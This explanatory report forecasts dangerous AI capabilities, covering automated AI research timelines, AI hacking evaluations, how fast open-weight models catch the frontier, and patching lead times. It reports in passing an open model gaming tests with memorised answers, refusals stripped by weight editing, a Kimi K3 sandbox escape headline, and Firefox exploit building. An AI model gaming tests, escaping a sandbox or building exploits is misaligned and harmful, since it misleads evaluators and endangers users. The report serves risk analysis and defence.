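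The previous break in the trend shows why waiting for more data may not be enough. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the break to April 2024, after which the best score on Epoch's general capabilities index grew almost twice as fast. For *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve and compared how well each predicted results that were not used to fit it. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a single jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Developers had found a new way of training, and even careful analysis of the earlier trend would not have revealed that in advance.

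These figures give a rough forecast range for the 160-hour horizon, from around the start of 2027 to the end of 2029. The earlier date assumes the larger token budget, AISI's faster doubling time and another seven-month jump. The later date assumes the smaller budget, the slower doubling time and no jump.

### Asking experts

Experts can consider factors that no benchmark covers, such as how hard it is to keep cells alive in a laboratory, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Wesney (2026) recounts in *Futures of Intelligence* that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for AI doing all tasks and 2116 for the automation of all occupations. An occupation is little more than a set of tasks, so most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording.

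Experts have also erred in both directions, so a forecaster cannot correct for a steady bias. They overestimated how much AI would help the novices in the laboratory trial, but some underestimated how much it would speed up AI research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a respected forecaster, expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. By November, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI.

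Expert knowledge also goes out of date quickly. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes people who spent eight hours on hard hacking challenges with the best chatbots of August 2025. Even participants with some security background found the challenges very difficult. In 2026, RAND found that people with no expertise could solve every one of those challenges by handing it to an AI agent, a model that can run commands and correct its own mistakes. An expert relying on the 2025 result would have given bad advice a year later.

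Adding more experts does not help much if they all rely on the same evidence. Many forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026 after reading a single METR report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people who issue the most alarmed forecasts as a small community, and many of their premises as hotly contested. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, who expect full automation of AI research by 2028, can see models that outsiders cannot, but they also have an incentive to impress investors.

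Experts seem most useful when the question is narrow. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop about automated AI research. Some observers see this automation as the start of a rapid acceleration, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Asking both groups when AI will reach a dangerous capability would not explain why their dates differ. Asking what share of research AI will do next year, and how much that will speed up progress, would at least show where they disagree.

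### Modelling automated AI research

Automated AI research affects every other forecast, because faster progress also shortens the doubling times for hacking and biology capabilities. If overall progress became twice as fast and hacking capability sped up equally, the 27-month wait in the example would shrink to about 13 months. Forecasters therefore try to directly model the feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research that produces better AI.

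Kwa's model is one of the simplest. Suppose AI does a fraction f of research tasks so quickly that they take almost no time. People can then concentrate on what is left, and the labour available for each remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). That factor is two when AI does half the work and 100 when it does 99%. Research also needs compute for experiments, so output rises much less than labour does. Kwa makes it proportional to

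(L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is human labour, C is compute, and α and ζ are numbers below one that set how much each matters. With α at 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, multiplying labour by 100 multiplies output by only 2.5. The output improves the algorithms, better algorithms raise f, and the cycle repeats. Working against it is the assumption that each improvement is harder to find than the last.

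Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research in January 2026, that algorithms were becoming five times as efficient each year, and that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. In the median result, AI would do more than 99% of AI research in 2032. That date was most sensitive to how quickly improvements become harder to find and how much more capable AI must be to take over more of the research. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours, deliberately kept some assumptions conservative, and put little weight on the exact year. Nobody can test the model against the past, because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025.

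Algorithmic progress is hard to measure, which is a problem for every model of this kind. Some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the apparent algorithmic progress is really the effect of more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this weakens the case for a runaway acceleration, but expects the effect to be small given how AI companies probably measure progress.

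The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, now expects the change far sooner than Kwa did. Its milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast on 10 November that AI would probably reach this milestone in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

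The group used several methods. A straight-line extrapolation of recent progress in research judgement gave July or September 2027, depending on whether the group allowed for uncertainty in its settings. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures for the share of its research tasks that AI handles gave late 2027, and extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Keeping only the full model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate for Anthropic gave a median of February 2027.

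That last result needs some caution because it assumes a speed-up that even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given a probability of under 4% less than three months earlier. The model produces such a speed-up only in rare futures where several settings are extreme at once. If the model's structure was wrong rather than its settings, those futures are a poor guide to what happens next. Lifland and colleagues say they could not work out why the model had failed. Their extrapolation of research judgement is a simplified version of the same model, so it is not an independent check. The group's other simple methods give somewhat later dates, from late 2027 to mid-2028.

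### The evidence for a speed-up

The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test results, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. The AI Futures Project estimated from these figures that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold.

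In Kwa's model, AI would have to do about 93% of the research to speed it up 1.7 times if α is 0.2, and 78% even at the top of Kwa's range for α. But in January, Kwa estimated that AI was doing no more than half. Either automation advanced very fast in 2026, or Kwa's model gives labour too little weight, or AI sped up research by less than 1.7 times.

METR's estimate does not rule out the last of these. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also cautioned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that easily checked tasks may exaggerate the gain and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic redacted most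 of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to rely more on METR's judgement. Employees reported on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence.

A rival explanation does not involve automated research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may have got the benefits of reasoning training later. If so, the speed-up would not be self-reinforcing, and extrapolating it into an explosion would be a mistake.

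Independent measurements give this some support. IFP, an American think tank, reported that Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own did. But Epoch AI tracks the best models from any company, so if Anthropic catches up with OpenAI, Anthropic's line gets steeper while the overall frontier's may not. Anthropic's figures also include models it has not released. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could still show a single step at Mythos followed by the old pace, but thinks the internal models rule that out. Outsiders cannot easily check this because they cannot test those models.

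OpenAI's data suggest that its models' loss (prediction error) has also begun to fall faster. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February, about seven times as fast.

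The OpenAI model that began solving long-standing mathematical problems had a loss of about 0.76. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects further new abilities to appear at around 0.70. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and under five months at the new one. Pachocki does not know what those abilities will be, and says nobody could have predicted which ones would appear at earlier levels.

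The steep fall in perplexity is weak evidence that AI is doing the research. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Similarly, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the fall to OpenAI solving a problem that had kept it from scaling up this stage of training for two years, which delivered the delayed gains all at once. Broader capability indexes do not show the same break. METR suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use long written reasoning, which would make perplexity and the capability indexes diverge, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

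### Bottlenecks and later dates

People who expect a longer wait usually accept that AI is good at coding but doubt that coding is what limits research. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. But it adds that the tasks AI does worst will take up more and more of their time, and that compute may also limit them. Kwa similarly argues that an eightfold rise in code at Anthropic does not mean research there is going eight times as fast.

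In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam rejects the time-horizon charts as a guide to real work. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam finds that AI handles much shorter tasks there than the charts imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than the trend predicted. Benchmark tasks need answers that a computer can mark, which leaves out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. This is a serious objection to forecasts about AI research, which is full of vague problems, but a weaker one to forecasts about hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

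The researcher Ege Erdil has one of the latest forecasts, a median of 2040 for full automation. For a date that late to be right, compute, data or the work AI does badly would have to hold progress back for years. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a bottleneck that would slow progress within 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding. Its evidence counts against a stall in 2027 but has almost no bearing on whether one comes in 2029.

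A forecaster can plan without settling on a date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. But he rejects any plan that would fail if one arrived that soon, or if it arrived later.

### How earlier forecasts fared

The AI Futures Project has published enough forecasts to allow a check of its record. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models had, largely because the group now expected less of a speed-up from partial automation. In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed little in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but complained that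 nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. In November, the group calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario. If METR's estimate is right, the December revision moved the expected speed-up from partial automation in the wrong direction.

Others who followed test results closely also underestimated the pace of progress. METR at first found that time horizons on software tasks doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the doubling time for the newest models at about 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the odds of fully automated AI research before 2028 because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast, and argued that automation that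 early would probably require a trend-breaking breakthrough. Within a year, Mythos Preview had beaten the trend in hacking, although that is still far from automating research.

The record is short, but so far high test scores have come sooner than forecasters expected. Practical results seem to have come later, judging by the novice trial and Naam's data from real workplaces. For a threshold that testers can check on a computer, such as the replica power network, it would be prudent to allow for a date at least a year and a half before the central forecast, because AISI's change of doubling time alone moved the forecast by more than that. A threshold that requires a novice to succeed in a laboratory needs a wide margin on the late side too.

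## Estimating how soon others get the same capability

A frontier developer can control who uses a dangerous capability only until someone else has a comparable model without the same restrictions. For hacking, this has recently taken about four to seven months, measured between public releases. How much a government can extend that time with compute controls depends on how the capability spreads.

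### How a capability spreads

The most visible way for others to get the same capability is open release, in which a developer publishes the weights of a model that has caught up with an older closed one. Hosting sites can remove a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misuse, but removal does not affect copies already downloaded. A compute control therefore has to act mainly before release, by making the model harder to train.

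Compute controls most affect rivals that train their own models independently, because a developer short of chips must train a smaller model or wait. But catching up can take surprisingly little compute. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, scores 148, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5. Its much less certain estimate for GPT-5 is eleven times higher. Both estimates are below 10^26 FLOP, the main reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order.

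A developer can also improve a model without repeating the largest part of its training. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. Scores on exploit-building tests more than doubled between the two models. In the *GLM-5.3* model card, Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, a later stage that teaches an existing base model particular skills. Post-training also needs compute, but a cap on the initial training run would not have prevented this improvement.

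Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese developers had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, which the operators mixed with unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. Chip controls do little against distillation, since the student benefits from computation that the teacher's developer has already done. Checking customers' identities or restricting access to the strongest models would probably do more.

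Just Security acknowledges that outsiders cannot easily measure how much a student model gains from distillation. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using barred Nvidia chips and large-scale distillation to build Kimi K3, which was released in July 2026. Some experts doubt that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable, according to Semafor's *View*.

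Theft of the weights could be the fastest route. A thief who copies them has the whole capability at once, perhaps before the developer has released the model, and without the filters on the developer's servers. Compute controls cannot prevent the copying, but they can limit how much the thief does with the model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert guessed in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that a model the size of Mythos Preview would need about 100 H100s to run, at roughly $10,000 a day. That cost would deter many criminals but hardly any governments. A forecaster has to give theft a separate probability because it can't be estimated from the lags between public releases.

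### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) was the institute's first public analysis of the lag. Testers took two open models that seemed to be the best at hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They then looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between release dates.

One set of tests had 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen were suitable for a technically minded person with little security knowledge, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months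 older, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI found the same matches with its full set of 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens.

The models did less well on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking. V4-Pro therefore lagged the leading models by more than seven months on this test, and AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months describes GLM-5.2 rather than V4-Pro.

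AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan. The earlier lag of 6 to 10 months comes from internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models through other suppliers, so real costs may differ. At the advertised prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if success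 varies by chance, but not if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it has probably overestimated the lag slightly. The more important limitation is that GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from February 2026, before the large jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether future open models would repeat those jumps.

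### Why the estimates differ

Other organisations estimate three to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives 6 to 7 months for hacking as of October 2026, based on GLM-5.3. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimated about four months for the same model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Lyptus Research compared hacking time horizons and found an average of 5.7 months, The Decoder reported.

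| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, reported in October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | about 4 months |
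| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of test probably explains most of the disagreement about GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's hacking index consists mostly of exploit-building tests, at which the model is relatively weak. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own figures for two kinds of test. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

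When a task is easy enough, other models can already do it. The security company AISLE gave eight models the piece of FreeBSD code containing a flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. All eight found the flaw, including a small open model that costs 11 cents per million tokens, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. But AISLE had already told the models where to look, and finding the right few lines in an entire operating system is much harder.

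Release schedules also affect the estimate. Z.ai released a new GLM model about every two months between February and August 2026. If each one matched the closed frontier of four months earlier, a capability that only just made it into one of these models would have taken four months to spread, while one that narrowly missed would have taken six, because it would have arrived with the next model. Someone planning for a particular capability needs the average of these delays, which is five months, rather than the four-month lag seen on each release day.

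Models may also score too high on tests because they saw the answers in training. In one set of tests by the security company Irregular, code that GLM-5.3 remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful attempts examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). If closed models rely less on remembered answers, open models' lag behind them would look shorter than it is. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered answers too, so the size of the error is unclear.

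These figures give mixed evidence on whether the lag is steadily shrinking. AISI's range fell between 2025 and mid-2026, which is good evidence that the lag narrowed on its own tests. Over roughly the same period, Epoch AI's average for general capability rose from three months to four. Epoch AI's October estimate for hacking is near the top of AISI's July range, but the two organisations used different tests, so the lag may not have grown since July. A forecaster would do better to assume that the lag stays between four and seven months than to extrapolate a decline towards zero.

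### Open models and Mythos Preview

In July 2026, clearly no open model had matched Mythos Preview. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the best American models. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the leaders. It completed the whole network in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench's 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice, while the leaders did so on an average of 20 flaws.

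Some of the leaders in that comparison were newer than Mythos Preview. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Kimi K3's 17 steps put it about level with Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. That gap fits AISI's range, even though Kimi K3 looks much weaker than the newest models.

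GLM-5.3 came much closer. Anthropic found that it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that chance could easily explain (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention, at a cost of $20.40. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and the model turned them into exploits for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each.

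Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reportedly asked the US government to consider restricting open models built by unauthorised distillation, so it has an interest in making GLM-5.3 look dangerous. But Lambert (2026), a defender of open models, also says in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 crosses the Mythos Preview threshold "by all measures".

Saying that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview goes a little too far. Counting back Epoch AI's 6 to 7 months from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview was public. Counting back CAISI's four months gives April, when it appeared. The case for a match is also weaker for long attacks than for single exploits. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the version of Mythos Preview Anthropic gave its partners completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. GLM-5.3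 completed only three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks even once. Irregular's tests are different, so this does not prove that GLM-5.3 is worse, but it does not support the claim that the two are equal.

An open model probably matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits after four to five months, but nobody seems to have shown that one can match it at whole intrusions. Even this partial match came sooner than many people expected. Anthropic had predicted that other companies would need 6 to 12 months to develop models of this class, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. In the same article, from July, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said no open model was close to Mythos at generating exploits.

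### Biology

Much less is known about the lag in biology, and the available tests don't measure it well. When OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. When so many models score near expert level, the test can't show how many months apart they are, so the similar scores don't mean the lag was close to zero for everything a weapon-maker needs.

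The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that a later comparison by the safety organisation SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that could have helped an attacker. CAISI also found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

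This difference in safeguards may matter more than a lag of a few months in capability. Since Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research requests, a would-be weapon-maker may get more help from a slightly weaker open model that answers everything. However, none of this evidence comes from a laboratory. Even leading closed models gave the Boston novices no clear benefit there, so a small lag on written tests is not evidence that open models can already guide a novice through the work.

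### Putting a lag into a forecast

A forecaster should measure the lag on the harmful task itself where possible. For the power-grid threshold, testers would run the same attack on the replica network with both closed and open models. They should also remove an open model's refusals and train it further on relevant tasks, since an attacker can do both. Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by editing its weights, and the model kept most of its normal abilities. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging an open model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it after fine-tuning. An open model that falls just short of a threshold at release might cross it a few weeks later.

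The estimates for a rival state and for a person with a computer should be separate. For hacking, a state's range might run from zero months, if its spies steal the weights, to about seven. For anyone able to rent a few dozen chips, 4 to 10 months seems reasonable. The upper end comes from AISI's 2025 tests and allows for another jump that open developers are slow to match. Someone limited to a home computer must wait longer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a gaming PC, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier's general performance within a year.

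Trend forecasts put frontier models at a 160-hour hacking horizon between the start of 2027 and the end of 2029. Adding a lag of 4 to 10 months, open models would reach it between about May 2027 and October 2030. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about when frontier models will get there. A government that waits to see the capability before acting no longer faces that uncertainty, but the difference between a 4-month and a 10-month lag could decide whether it acts in time.

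Faster progress at the frontier would make this harder to estimate. If hacking horizons double every 4.7 months, an open model seven months behind has a horizon about 36% as long as the frontier's. If the frontier moved twice as fast and the lag stayed at seven months, that figure would fall to about 13%. If open developers kept it at 36%, the lag would halve to three and a half months. Automated AI research could widen the gap in horizons, because it most helps the companies with the best models and the most compute, while distillation helps narrow it.

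The lag between releases also differs from the delay before an attack. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) separates the lag from the time an attacker takes to switch to the new model and the time needed to carry out an attack. Lambert's experience shows how hard these times are to judge. Early in the autumn, Lambert wrote that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. By 30 October, after a wave of critical software flaws and reported hacks, Lambert still largely held that view but was nervous about it.

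The public lag can understate or overstate how much warning a government has, because developers have models before they release them. Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese developer finishes an equivalent in June and publishes the weights in August. The public lag is four months. A government that tested the American model in January would have seven months of warning before anyone could download the capability, three more than the public lag implies. But the Chinese government could have the capability in June, only two months after the American release.

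Both kinds of delay occur in practice. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks for more safety tests and gave selected security partners access first, and Anthropic has limited its strongest Mythos models to vetted organisations. A government can learn about domestic models by requiring tests before release, but it has to rely on intelligence to learn about a rival's unreleased models. Without good intelligence, the low end of the estimated time until a rival state has the same capability should stay close to zero.

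## Estimating how long countermeasures take

AISI estimates a diffusion lag of four to seven months for hacking, which is long enough for a browser developer to fix hundreds of flaws. Governments, however, have given themselves until the 2030s to replace their encryption. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the countermeasure lead time separately for each defence. Much of that lead time is often spent waiting for users to install a defence that already exists.

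### Research, production and adoption

A defence goes through three stages. During research, people find the weakness and work out a remedy. During production, they make enough of it, which takes almost no time for software but may take a new factory for a vaccine. During adoption, users install the remedy, replace their equipment or get vaccinated. If each stage starts when the one before it ends, the lead time is

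L = R + P + A

where R, P and A are the lengths of the three stages, and A runs until the slowest adopter that matters has finished.

The electricity companies in the power-grid example needed 30 months. Suppose engineers take six months to design and test safer equipment, and factories take nine months to make it. Three companies then need 4, 8 and 15 months to install it. The companies are safe after 24 months on average, but an attacker can choose one that is still vulnerable, so the region is safe only when the slowest company finishes, after 30 months.

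Which adopters matter depends on the harm. One unprotected company may be enough to black out a region, but a vaccination campaign can stop an epidemic without reaching everyone, because immune people also slow the spread to others. The stages can also overlap, in which case adding up their durations overestimates the total time. For example, a vaccine maker can start production before its trials end if someone agrees to pay for doses that may turn out to be useless.

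### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could use it first. Through Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software could use the model to search their own code for flaws. According to Anthropic, the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and other developers would soon have similar models.

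Repairs came quickly where a well-staffed organisation searched its own code. Mozilla had fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox 148 with help from Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the company then found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150 with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla warned that other teams might have to set aside all other work to do the same, but concluded that defenders finally had a chance to win.

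Much of the internet also depends on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and repairs there have been much slower. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report from 22 May, states that Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws as serious in the more than 1,000 open-source projects Anthropic scanned. People had checked 1,752 of these flaws and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75.

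Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, according to the same report. That average presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched, so the true figure must be longer. Some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier found it odd that so few flaws had been patched and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

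Anthropic's main explanation in May was that it was still early. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the maintainers 90 days before publishing it, and most of that time remained. Six months later, this no longer explains the whole gap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 open-source flaws. Many of the 5,087 were recent additions, but Anthropic's public ledger already listed 2,736 findings on 8 September. Even if all 629 patches were for those older findings, maintainers had patched only 23% of them after nearly three months.

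The true share is probably somewhat higher, because maintainers often fix flaws without announcing it. Counts of the fixes also differ. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 fixes in the ledger on 2 November, 15 more than in September. That count is almost certainly too low, because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and VulnCheck's own researcher had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic.

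Checking the model's findings has been the main bottleneck. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic then released a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves. This reduces Anthropic's backlog but gives more work to maintainers, who were already overloaded. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, reviewed 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

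The partners have found far more flaws than Anthropic's own scans. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that they found at least 129,000 between April and July, but this total does not show how many they repaired. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger programme. The larger programme's least restricted tier is for organisations that test safety-critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers.

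### The Firefox test

Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Developers of open-source software often publish the corrected code before the patch reaches users, so attackers may be able to start during this interval, called the patch gap. Until recently, exploiting the gap took either a skilled person's time or access to a restricted frontier model.

Epoch AI's test on six Firefox releases showed that the open-weight GLM-5.3 can do it too. The researchers ran the model in a sandbox without internet access (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They gave it a particular version of Firefox and the public record of code changes made after its release, and asked it to build, without human help, a web page that could read files from any visitor's computer.

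The six releases came out between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop and cost about $1,000, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). A similar attempt on Chrome failed after the researchers spent around $100,000.

Besides the patch gap, every attack relied on an unpublished flaw, which the model found again each time. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. A new attack would need another such flaw, so the test probably overstates how easily a criminal could repeat the attack today. But Firefox is among the better-defended programs, and Bogaart and colleagues point out that phone operating systems and router software have patch gaps too.

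Suppose a fix becomes public on day 0 and reaches users on day 14, and a hospital finishes testing and installs it on day 44. If an attacker needs two days to turn the fix into an attack, the hospital is exposed for 42 days. The exposure would fall to 20 days if the developer and the hospital each took half as long, but finding the flaw sooner would not shorten it.

Attackers have become faster. An adviser at the security company Recorded Future said they took an average of 24 hours to exploit a flaw in 2026, down from 72 hours the year before. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reported these figures in July, before GLM-5.3 came out.

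### The October 2026 wave

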